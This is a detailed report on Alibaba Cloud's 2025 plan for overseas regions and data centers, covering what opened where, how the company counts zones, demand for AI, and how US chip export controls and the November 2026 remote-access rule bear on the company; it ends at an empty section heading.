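# Alibaba Cloud's 2025 plan for new overseas regions and data centers

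## What Alibaba Cloud announced in 2025 and what has opened

Alibaba Cloud, started in 2009, is the cloud-computing arm of Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company. It rents out servers, storage, databases and networks over the internet, as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure do, and sells access to Qwen, the group's family of AI models. Citing the research firm Gartner, Alibaba Cloud (2024) says it has led the Asia-Pacific market in rented computing infrastructure, by revenue, since 2018. Most of its network is in China, but on 24 September 2025 it announced an expansion in eight places abroad (the 2025 plan). By the end of October 2026 it had announced openings in all eight.

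A data center is a building, or part of one, full of servers. Alibaba Cloud's customer guide, *Regions and zones*, defines a region as a geographic area that contains the company's data centers, and an availability zone as a part of a region with its own power and network. If one zone fails, the others should keep running, so customers who want that protection spread their servers over two zones. A second data center in a region can therefore be valuable even if it adds little capacity. Mexico, for instance, still had only one zone in March 2026.

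Training builds an AI model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips wired together, while inference can run at smaller sites close to users. When a company announces "a new data center," it could be for training, inference, or just ordinary web hosting.

### The announcement and its forerunners

At its annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Alibaba Cloud (2025) said it would launch its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai "in the coming year". It also promised service centers in Indonesia and Germany to give customers round-the-clock support in several languages. Its network at the time had 91 availability zones in 29 regions.

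The company did not say how many data centers it would build in each place or how large they would be, and Dubai was the only city it named. One small site in each of the eight places would have been enough to keep the promise, which is a low bar for judging delivery.

Only Brazil, France and the Netherlands were new to the network, and part of the rest continued a program from May 2024. Alibaba Cloud (2024) announced then that it would open its first region in Mexico and more data centers in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and South Korea within three years. The Mexican region opened in February 2025, when TechNode Global gave the company's total as 87 zones in 29 regions. A third Malaysian data center opened on 1 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Alibaba Cloud announces new data centres in Malaysia, the Philippines* (2025), and South Korea gained its second at about the same time. The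 company's own lists are consistent with these openings. In March 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones in which ALB is available*, which covers a single networking service, had one zone in Seoul and two in Kuala Lumpur. A year later the company listed two in Seoul and three in Kuala Lumpur.

By September 2025 Alibaba Cloud had done what it promised in 2024 for Mexico, Malaysia and South Korea, and it was promising more in each. Some double counting is possible because the 2024 plan runs until May 2027, so the company could credit a Malaysian or South Korean site that opened in 2026 to either plan. Japan and Dubai were not in the 2024 plan, though the company had operated data centers in both since 2016.

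### Promise and delivery

The first site to open was Alibaba Cloud's second Dubai data center, which launched in October 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Second Data Center in Dubai* (2025). This was within a month of the company announcing its plan, so the site was presumably close to ready by then. Alibaba Cloud has since added two data centers in Japan, announcing its fourth there on 11 March 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, 2026) and its fifth on 18 June 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, 2026).

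June 2026 was the busiest month for openings. Alibaba Cloud opened two data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026), and launched a Paris region with two zones (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Its summary of the month's openings also included Mexico but didn't give the number of sites. The company's zone lists show one Mexican zone in March and two in July, so it added one.

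A third South Korean data center followed in August, as TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud adds a third data center in South Korea* (2026) reported. Two more opened in Brazil later that month, in what Fierce Network's *Alibaba Cloud launches first cloud region in Brazil* described as the company's first region in South America. w.media's *Alibaba Cloud's first South American region goes online in Brazil* (2026) reported the launch on 28 August. The last of the set, two data centers in the new Amsterdam region, opened on 29 October (Alibaba Cloud, 2026).

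| Place | Promise of September 2025 | Opening announced | City or area | New data centers | New region or addition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Additional | October 2025 | Dubai | 1 | Addition | Dubai Media Office |
| Japan | Additional | 11 March and 18 June 2026 | Tokyo region | 2 | Addition | Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba Cloud |
| Malaysia | Additional | June 2026 | Johor | 2 | New region | Computer Weekly |
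| France | First | 17 June 2026 | Paris | 2 | New region | Alibaba Cloud |
| Mexico | Additional | June 2026 | No city given | 1 | Addition | Alibaba Cloud |
| South Korea | Additional | August 2026 | Seoul region | 1 | Addition | TechNode |
| Brazil | First | Late August 2026 | São Paulo state | 2 | New region | Fierce Network |
| Netherlands | First | 29 October 2026 | Amsterdam | 2 | New region | Alibaba Cloud |

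That makes thirteen data centers and four new regions. There is good evidence that most of them are running. By July 2026, Alibaba Cloud's list of zones that customers can choose from included the new ones in Paris, Johor, Tokyo and Mexico, along with two in Dubai. The other three openings, in Brazil, the Netherlands and South Korea, came after that version of the list. A certification body lists the Brazilian and Dutch sites on its register, but the only evidence for the South Korean opening is the company's announcement.

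On the most natural reading of its press release, Alibaba Cloud opened the five additions on time. The phrase "in the coming year" comes at the end of the clause about those five, and the last of them, in South Korea, opened about five weeks before the year ended. On this reading, the company set no date for its first data centers in France, Brazil and the Netherlands. The French and Brazilian ones still opened within twelve months, and the one in Amsterdam opened five weeks after the anniversary of the announcement. The press release is loosely worded, so the phrase could also cover all eight places. In that case the Amsterdam data center was late, but five weeks would be a minor delay for a program of this kind.

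### Why the network totals mislead

Alibaba Cloud includes a running total of its zones and regions in most of these announcements, but the totals are a poor guide to what it has built. In June 2026 it reported 105 zones in 32 regions. It then added one site to an existing region in South Korea and two in a new region in Brazil, which should have brought the total to 108 zones in 33 regions. After the Brazilian opening, Fierce Network gave the total as 106 zones in 31 regions, two fewer of each than expected.

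The most likely explanation is that Alibaba Cloud is closing two small regions in China. Its July list adds up to 105 zones in 32 regions, including Nanjing and Fuzhou, which have one zone each and are labeled "Closing Down". Without them, there are 103 zones in 30 regions. Adding the South Korean site makes 104 zones in 30 regions, the total given in IT之家's *阿里云韩国第三数据中心上线，全球基础设施将达104个可用区* (2026), a Chinese technology news report of 18 August. Then adding Brazil makes 106 zones in 31 regions.

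The arithmetic fits at every step, but this is still an inference. There appears to be no public notice giving a closing date for either city, or company statement that it changed how it counts. Both regions already had the label in March 2026, so Alibaba Cloud may have shut them over the summer or just stopped counting them while they wound down. It was more open about earlier withdrawals. In 2024 it told customers that its data centers in India would stop operating on 15 July and those in Australia on 30 September, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Alibaba to exit data centers in Australia and India* (2024).

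The totals also mix overseas expansion with growth at home. On 11 March 2026 Alibaba Cloud counted 94 zones, and in June it counted 105. It presented the new total as the result of its openings in France, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico, yet those openings account for only six of the eleven extra zones. Most of the other five were probably in mainland China. A page for the company's server-rental service, Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones*, had 92 zones in March. Of the thirteen that the July list adds, seven are in places that belong to the 2025 plan, one is in Singapore and five are in mainland China, two of them in a wholly new region at Zhongwei. (The March page covers one service only, so a few of these zones may be older than they look.)

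In September, Alibaba Cloud (2026) reported 107 zones in 31 regions, one zone more than in late August, but no opening under the plan accounts for the extra zone. Amsterdam then brought the total to 109 zones in 32 regions. From September 2025 to October 2026, the network grew by a net 18 zones and three regions, while the plan produced 13 data centers and four regions, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

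Zones also have no standard size, so Mexico's two zones add as much to the total as two of Beijing's twelve, regardless of how many servers each has. In July, 62 of the 105 zones were in mainland China. The total excluded another 25 zones, which Alibaba Cloud lists separately, in clouds for Chinese financial and government customers.

### Owners, power and size

Ownership of the buildings is only partly public. BSI, the British standards body, has certified Alibaba Cloud under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and lists the sites by address in its *Check company, site and product certificates*. The certificate covers data center operation "based on third-party IDC" (internet data center), which suggests that Alibaba Cloud rents space from specialist operators. Some entries support that reading. Two of the Johor addresses are campuses of DayOne, a data center operator,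 and one Mexican site is named "TerraNova QROSA01 (Alibaba)". Outside the eight places, the register lists an address in Woking, England, that includes the name of Digital Realty, another operator.

However, the same wording applies to the whole certificate, including sites in China that carry Alibaba's own name, so it does not prove that the company rents every overseas site. The register lists addresses but no landlords for Brazil, France and the Netherlands.

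The addresses show that the company uses city names loosely. One of the two sites in its "Amsterdam" region is at Schiphol-Rijk, near the airport, and the other is in Rotterdam. The fourth and fifth Japanese data centers, which Alibaba Cloud placed in Tokyo, appear to be in Saitama and Inzai, in prefectures neighboring Tokyo. The Brazilian sites are in Osasco and Vinhedo, both in São Paulo state.

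Counting addresses does not give a better total than counting zones. BSI lists three addresses around Paris for a region with two zones, three in Johor for what the company calls two data centers, and only two in South Korea, where the company claims three. It also lists two in Atlanta, labeled AZ1 and AZ2, although the company's public list in July did not include an Atlanta region. An extra address might be a network site, a second building in the same zone, or a facility not yet open to customers. The register is much more useful for finding out where Alibaba Cloud operates than what it sells there.

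The largest gap in what the company has disclosed is the size of the sites. Its announcements do not give the electrical capacity in megawatts, the usual measure of a data center, for any of the thirteen. The company has also not disclosed floor area, the number and type of chips, or the terms of any leases. It does list the services at each site, which are much the same from place to place: computing, storage, networking, security, and databases. The lists show that each site belongs to a general-purpose cloud, but not whether any of them also holds a large cluster of AI chips.

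The only cost figure comes from NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site, which reported in May 2026 that Alibaba had allocated more than $4 billion to the data centers in this expansion, out of a group-wide budget of 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure. Spread evenly over thirteen sites, this would be about $300 million each. That average is unreliable, however, because the sum may cover other places, may exclude the servers, and is not broken down by country.

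### The plan of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, one day short of a year after announcing the 2025 plan, Alibaba Cloud announced another at that year's Apsara Conference. It would open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands and expand its data centers in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong. Like the 2025 plan, the new one has three first regions and five expansions, and four of its eight locations were also in the earlier plan. Both plans list the Netherlands as a first region. Amsterdam was therefore the last delivery under the 2025 plan and the first under the new one, and adding the two plans together would count it twice. This time the phrase "over the next 12 months" comes at the start of the sentence and covers the new regions as well as the expansions, so the September 2027 deadline is less open to dispute.

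## Demand for AI as the reason for the expansion

Alibaba Cloud attributes its 2025 plan to customer demand for AI. Feifei Li, who runs its international business, said the expansion "is designed to meet this accelerating demand" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). This explains thirteen data centers in eight places only if demand for AI is growing fast, meeting it requires sites near the customers, and the new sites serve that demand. The evidence for fast growth is strong, but most of it seems to come from China. The other two conditions are only partly met.

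### Growth, and where it happens

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 26% to 33.4 billion yuan in April to June 2025, the last full quarter before the announcement, according to Digital Commerce 360. In July to September 2026, it rose 53% to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Revenue from outside customers grew by 64%, so demand from outside Alibaba contributed to the increase.

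AI accounts for much of this growth. Products that Alibaba classes as AI-related brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the latest quarter, and their revenue has at least doubled year on year for thirteen quarters in a row, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). They therefore contributed at least about 9 billion of the 21 billion yuan increase in cloud revenue, or over 40%. The buyers include Alibaba's own AI laboratory and companies in internet services, cars, robotics, finance and biotechnology, according to 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*.

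In February 2025, Alibaba committed to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, according to Parameter's *Alibaba (BABA) Stock Jumps 9% After CEO Boosts AI Spending*. That September, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would "plan to add more" but gave no new total (Li, 2025). Two months later, management said the original figure might be "on the low side" (MarketBeat, 2025).

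Alibaba put its capital spending on AI and cloud at about 120 billion yuan for the four quarters to September 2025. A year later, the whole group spent almost that much in six months: 67.8 billion yuan in April to June 2026 and 50.5 billion in July to September, which was up 60% from the same quarter of 2025. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) gives both quarterly figures and adds that Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. Some of the increase came from higher component prices and the timing of purchases, so capacity probably grew more slowly than spending.

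In September 2026 Alibaba also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide by 2032 (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). After the US tightened its chip rules in November, Wu said the company might lower this target (钛媒体, *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). He also expected cloud revenue to grow by only 30% to 45% in the next year. He described this as a supply problem, since customers still wanted more computing than the market could provide.

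It is much harder to tell how much of this happens abroad, because Alibaba does not appear to publish a split of its cloud revenue or capital spending between China and other countries. The best available evidence on revenue is one consultant's judgment, which gives no figure. Chan reported that Jacob Cooke of WPIC, a consultancy in Beijing, said Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue comes "significantly from China" and that Chinese companies still have a lot of "untapped demand".

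The only spending figure for the overseas data centers is NeoFeed's report of $4 billion or more. That is a little over 7% of the 380 billion yuan budget, which NeoFeed converted to $55 billion, and about half of what the group spent in July to September 2026. Even if the true figure, with servers included, were three times as high, nearly four fifths of the budget would still go to other things.

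Alibaba's results are good evidence of demand for AI in China but weak evidence of demand in São Paulo or Amsterdam. The overseas program is small enough that demand from AI customers abroad could still explain it, but the group's growth figures cannot establish that.

The timing of the expansion also does not show whether demand for AI caused it. Six large cloud providers, including Alibaba, opened 15 regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) judged that the companies had probably planned these regions before the boom in AI spending. That is consistent with Alibaba's only opening that year, in Mexico, which it had promised in May 2024. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud plans to more than double global modular data center capacity* (2026) reports Alibaba Cloud's claim that its modular construction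 method can deliver a large AI data center in about 100 days, so the company could have planned some of the sites that opened in 2026 in response to recent demand.

### When a site has to be near its users

Latency, the delay before a response reaches the user, grows with distance. It matters a lot for online games and payments but less for a chatbot, which may take several seconds to write an answer, so an extra fraction of a second to cross an ocean is hard to notice. Voice assistants are more sensitive to latency, as are AI agents that must query many other systems one after another.

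Cloud companies were building data centers near their customers long before the current demand for AI. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) quotes Amazon's 2007 explanation for its first European data centers, which was that developers there wanted the same service "but with lower latency and local data storage".

Providers also build for two reasons that are not specific to AI. The first is that rules on data storage can force them to build locally. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry, lists Russia, China and Turkey as countries where such laws lead to more construction. None of the three is in the 2025 plan, although Turkey is in the plan that followed it. The second reason is backup, which is probably the best explanation for Mexico's second zone.

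Training a model is different because no user is waiting for a reply. A company can train wherever chips and power are available, then copy the finished model to sites near its users. Distance still matters when the training data are very large. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a plan for physics computing, discusses how to choose a cloud region for heavy work of this kind. The region has to be big enough and to offer GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, which many regions lack. It should also be close to the experiments' own computing sites, because the customer pays for long data transfers. A small new region would be a poor choice for size and GPU availability, though Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed how large its new ones are.

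Cloud companies normally spread their sites over many countries. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) used a language model to identify AI data centers around the world and estimated what drew each company to its locations. It found that the large cloud providers were expanding to cover more markets and reduce latency, while technology companies that build mainly for their own products put more weight on renewable power and efficient operation. By this account, being near users matters to companies that sell AI computing, but as part of a wider effort to cover markets.

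### What the new sites sell

Alibaba Cloud opened in Brazil with standard cloud services such as computing, storage and databases, and AI services for businesses were to follow in stages, according to 凤凰网's *阿里云巴西节点正式开服，全球基础设施扩展至31个地域* (2026). The planned services included a protected environment for running AI agents, an agent that analyzes data, and an assistant for data engineers. w.media also reported that the company "plans to introduce" AI services.

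Japan got more AI services, and got them sooner. The fifth Japanese data center offers much the same general services, but on the day it opened, Alibaba Cloud also made Model Studio, its platform for building applications on AI models, available in its Japan region. The platform came with Qwen3.7-Plus, then the latest Qwen model, and models from other companies. Alibaba Cloud was also selling AI agents for managing and analyzing databases, and said it would "soon" add a video generator and a model that handles speech, images and text.

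The services offered in Japan are inference services, so the country is a fair example of a site that serves nearby demand for AI. But Alibaba Cloud had already been selling general computing there for ten years. The company says Japanese demand comes from retail, gaming, entertainment and manufacturing, and customers in any of these industries may be renting capacity in the new data center for their websites as well as their chatbots.

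The order of events in Brazil is weaker evidence against the AI explanation than it looks, because a provider has to install computing and storage before it can offer AI services. Customers can also rent servers and run Qwen's downloadable models themselves, and 4Linux, one of Alibaba Cloud's Brazilian partners, helps businesses use them. Still, if unmet demand for AI had been the main reason for opening in Brazil, the company would probably have had its AI products ready on the first day.

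### Chinese customers, low prices and market share

Alibaba Cloud also builds abroad to follow its Chinese customers, which is one of its oldest reasons for expanding. By 2017 more than 100 Chinese software companies that export were using it, according to research that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite. The company still wants this business. 凤凰网 reported that the Brazilian region would serve Chinese and international companies operating in the country as well as local ones. NeoFeed's sources at Alibaba described a related pitch, that companies doing business both in China and elsewhere need an "Eastern cloud" alongside their "Western cloud".

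The balance may be changing. Chen Jing, a researcher at a Chinese technology think tank, told Ma that Chinese providers used to serve mainly Chinese businesses overseas and now compete for local companies too. Chen attributed the change to demand for AI, stricter data rules and the need to secure computing and power. But Chen also thought that demand varied by region, with Southeast Asia looking for cheap cloud services and the Middle East for large AI projects. If that is right, one explanation is unlikely to fit both Johor and Dubai. (Ma was writing for *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in presenting the expansion as a success.)

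Local companies in most of these markets already have several cloud providers to choose from. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all had regions in Brazil and Mexico by January 2026, according to S&P Global. NeoFeed, citing Synergy Research, puts the world cloud market at $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with shares of 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft, 14% for Google and 4% each for Alibaba and Oracle. Since most of Alibaba's network is in China, its share in the rest of the world is presumably well below 4%.

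A latecomer in that position can compete on price. NeoFeed reported that Alibaba would promise Brazilian customers prices up to 30% lower than those of rivals such as Amazon. The report described a sales strategy three months before the launch, and many discounts could be smaller than 30%, so it is weak evidence of what customers now pay. One executive who was open to hearing the offer thought Alibaba's arrival should at least affect competitors' prices. The appeal of lower prices doesn't depend on AI, since a retailer can save money by moving an ordinary database.

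Alibaba also has a strategic motive. It wants more than $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, according to 饶. Its cloud revenue from all customers is about $36 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reported Wu's prediction that only five or six global cloud platforms will eventually dominate. A company that believes this has good reason to pay for a foothold in Europe and Latin America before there is much customer demand there.

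These motives overlap with the AI explanation, because a customer that comes for cheap servers may later buy AI services, and vice versa. Most plausibly, AI raised the expected return on an expansion that Alibaba Cloud already had commercial reasons to make. That would explain why the company sped up in 2026, without implying that it chose the eight places for their AI customers.

### Research on where US and Chinese clouds build

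Lehdonvirta and colleagues used public sources to list every availability zone that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent had in October 2023. Of the 526 zones they found, 316 were outside the United States and mainland China, in 37 countries and territories. US companies had 219 of those 316 zones and Chinese companies had 97.

They then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how different factors change the odds of an outcome. If p is the probability that a given zone belongs to a US company, their main model is:

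ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × imports + β₂ × exports + β₃ × cooperation + β₄ × conflict

The import and export measures compare a country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. The cooperation measure records whether the country is a formal US ally or belongs to a Chinese-led security group. The conflict measure records whether it has been in a military dispute with either power since 1990. A shift of one standard deviation in imports toward the United States raised the odds of a US owner by 46%. The same shift in cooperation raised the odds by 35%, and a shift toward conflict with the United States cut them by a third. Exports made no clear difference to the odds.

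Lehdonvirta and colleagues interpret the import result as a sign of demand, with cloud companies building where local customers and exporters from their own country give them business. This supports the idea that Alibaba Cloud follows Chinese trade, but the sample is small. When the researchers allowed each country its own baseline, the effects pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant. The model also has no measure of demand for AI, and the data predate most of the recent AI spending, so the study cannot test Alibaba's explanation directly.

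Malaysia fits the trade pattern well. It imports far more from China than from the United States, and in 2023 all the zones the study found there were Chinese. Alibaba's other choices fit less well. The model would predict mostly American clouds in five of the eight places, because France and the Netherlands are NATO members and Japan, South Korea and Brazil are designated US allies. However, the model predicts the balance between American and Chinese clouds, not whether a Chinese company will enter a market. Two zones in Paris are compatible with a French market that remains overwhelmingly American, and one would expect a small competitor to seek customers where its rivals are strongest.

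## Moving computing abroad under US chip export controls

Access to American chips is another possible reason for the 2025 plan. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI processors to China, and some Chinese companies have responded by using those chips in other countries. Alibaba appears to be one of them, mostly as a tenant in Southeast Asian data centers owned by other firms. No public evidence links the thirteen new sites to this practice. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, which could make it less dependent on American ones at home and abroad.

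### Chips at Alibaba Cloud's own sites

Alibaba could not lawfully avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a subsidiary abroad. Controlled chips are those that need a US license for export to certain countries or companies. From 17 November 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a license to send them to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the site was in Paris or São Paulo. The rule gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider with a site outside China, a description that fits Alibaba Cloud. BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training AI models.

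This applied in all eight host countries of the 2025 plan. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, was also in a group of countries where every buyer of controlled chips needed a license, and BIS said it would presume denial there for buyers with a Chinese parent. Alibaba Cloud could lawfully have American AI chips abroad if BIS granted a license, if the chips were among the less powerful ones covered by a notification procedure, or if it had installed them before the rule. None of these routes would have supplied large numbers of Nvidia's best processors without the US government's consent.

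The law became less clear in 2025. That January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for controlled chips worldwide. The rule also incorporated the existing license requirement for the most powerful chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the new rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026) explains that exporters then had to work out whether the older requirement had lapsed too. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied throughout.

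The same guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using the chips they had until further notice, but *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that it did not define the term. Rosenbaum and Levitt also note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had added to the confusion earlier that month by finding that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, and so could not formally take effect until the government submitted it to Congress.

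Alibaba Cloud announced the 2025 plan and opened its first new sites during this year of doubt. A supplier who thought the old requirement had lapsed might have sold chips to an Alibaba subsidiary without a license. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but Alibaba Cloud's announcements do not name the AI chips at the new sites, so the possibility cannot be ruled out. Alibaba Cloud runs these sites under its own name and lists them on its website, which makes them an unlikely choice for using controlled chips discreetly.

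### Computing rented from other companies

With remote access, a customer uses chips in a data center in another country over a network, without owning or receiving them. US export controls had long not restricted this. In 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of Nvidia processors in a neighboring company's Malaysian data center, even if it needed a license to install one of them in its own.

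BIS knew about this gap when it wrote the 2023 rule. It asked for public comments on what to do about customers who train large AI models on rented computing, and on how cloud providers could identify them. It did not regulate the practice for another three years.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were using the gap to train their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The report relied on unnamed sources, but later evidence about Alibaba's contracts is consistent with it.

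That evidence comes from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed records of 110 contract approvals that Megaspeed made in 2024 and 2025, and AsiaOne published its account as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The headline figure is in Singapore dollars and equals US$13.3 billion. Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems that use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than any Washington had agreed to let into China.

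Both entries amend an existing agreement to supply computing power, so they may overlap, and adding them could count some systems twice. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If the systems are of the same kind, Apex's deposit was as large as the full price of the order, which is a lot for a customer renting computing power. It looks more like payment for hardware that the supplier will own.

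That distinction could matter legally because the 2023 rule required a license for chips exported "for" a company with a Chinese parent, such as Apex. If a supplier buys chips with one customer's money to serve only that customer, a regulator could argue that the chips were exported for that customer. The opposing argument is that Apex was buying a service, which BIS had said for years was outside its rules. No court appears to have settled the question.

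According to AsiaOne, the records do not identify who ultimately used the computing power or show whether Chinese companies had remote access to it. They also do not show any hardware reaching China. They are good evidence that an Alibaba company committed billions of dollars to export-controlled chips in Southeast Asia, but only suggestive evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on them.

On 23 November 2026 the US government blacklisted both Apex and Megaspeed, citing concerns that advanced computing equipment might be diverted to unauthorized users. Alibaba disputed the decision on Apex and said the company had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has also denied wrongdoing. Alibaba's denial, as reported, addresses diversion but not the separate accusation of remote access, so it could be true even if Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou used all of the systems remotely.

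Reuters previously reported that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing in Southeast Asia. NeoFeed's figure for Alibaba's own overseas data centers is more than $4 billion. Neither number is precise, and part of the $4.2 billion may be refundable, but Alibaba seems to have committed about as much to other companies' data centers in Southeast Asia as to its own expansion on four continents under the 2025 plan.

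The two programs also differ in geography. The Megaspeed records cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, but only Malaysia is in the 2025 plan. If Alibaba had chosen its new regions as places to use controlled chips, the locations would probably overlap more. Johor is the most plausible exception, because it is a center for rented computing and Alibaba Cloud's own sites there appear to be in another operator's buildings. However, if Alibaba rents only the building and brings its own servers, it needs a license for the chips in them.

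### Alibaba's own chips

Alibaba plans to list its chip division, T-Head, in Hong Kong. In September 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called T-Head's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to Chan. Two months later Wu told analysts that T-Head's current chips could fully support the training of even very large models, and that production would ramp up in 2027 or 2028. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports both statements. Wu had good reason to sound confident, since he was speaking to investors days after a new US rule had threatened the company's supply. The production date is more informative because it implies that Alibaba cannot yet make enough of these chips to replace the American ones.

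Executives at Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, were more candid. They said that Chinese chips were enough for inference, which needed a "surprisingly limited number" of them, but that Tencent's next AI model would take longer to train. If Alibaba is in a similar position, it could run Qwen on its own chips for customers in Brazil or France well before it could train models without Nvidia chips. It is not publicly known whether Alibaba has installed any T-Head chips at the new sites.

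US rules also cover some chips that factories outside China make for Chinese designers, because many of these factories use American tools or software. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new US rule gives factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a designer's chip is not a controlled one. This could make it harder for T-Head to have chips made abroad, though it matters less for chips it can have made in China.

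### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. The first of its two main parts concerns remote access and applies worldwide. Anyone who exports or transfers controlled chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules.

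A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard server version of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

So the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, assuming aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. (Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, which assume the chip can skip zeros, but US rules do not count that.) Newer chips use up the allowance faster. A Blackwell processor of the kind Nvidia sells in racks of 72 has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the limit and a fifth rack would exceed it.

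The count covers the computing provided to Chinese companies, not the size of the data center. Morrison Foerster reads the license requirement as applying to access above the limit, whether at a single site or across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as one. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster between connected buildings. An operator that bought chips for other customers may also need a license to offer them later to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export.

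Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue to do so without one may "face future export restrictions". That would be serious for an operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that already has all the hardware it wants.

The other main part of the rule restricts chip exports by destination. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now need a license to send controlled chips to Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries, including one with the United Arab Emirates. It therefore restricts chip exports to three of the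 eight places in the 2025 plan (Brazil, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates), though it singles out only the first two.

Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five named countries without a license, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The remote-access controls also exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Alibaba is one of the world's largest online retailers, so it may be able to keep renting American chips to decide which products to show its shoppers, but it could not use this exemption to train Qwen.

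### What the rule changes for Alibaba

Alibaba Cloud has needed a license for controlled chips at its own regions since November 2023, and the rule keeps that requirement. In Brazil and Malaysia, the rule extends it to local companies. A Brazilian operator that wanted to buy Nvidia chips and share them with Alibaba previously needed no license, but would now need one whoever its customers were. Amazon and Microsoft can keep supplying their Brazilian regions under the exemption for American companies, which gives them an advantage in selling AI services there.

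The export controls have little effect on ordinary cloud services, which are most of what Alibaba Cloud first offered in Brazil, because these services do not run on controlled chips. Its AI services there are more exposed. The company could run them on its own processors or on American chips below the control limits, but either choice might make them slower or more expensive than competitors' services.

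The rule affects rented computing most. If each system in Apex's order is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as the price suggests, the 440 systems would have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion, roughly 100 times what a data center can provide to Chinese companies without a license. Spreading them over a few sites would not bring them under the limit. Apex and Megaspeed are also blacklisted, which would remain an obstacle even if BIS were generous with licenses.

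The legal position of the older contracts is less clear. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice may well challenge those assertions.

### The dispute over the rule

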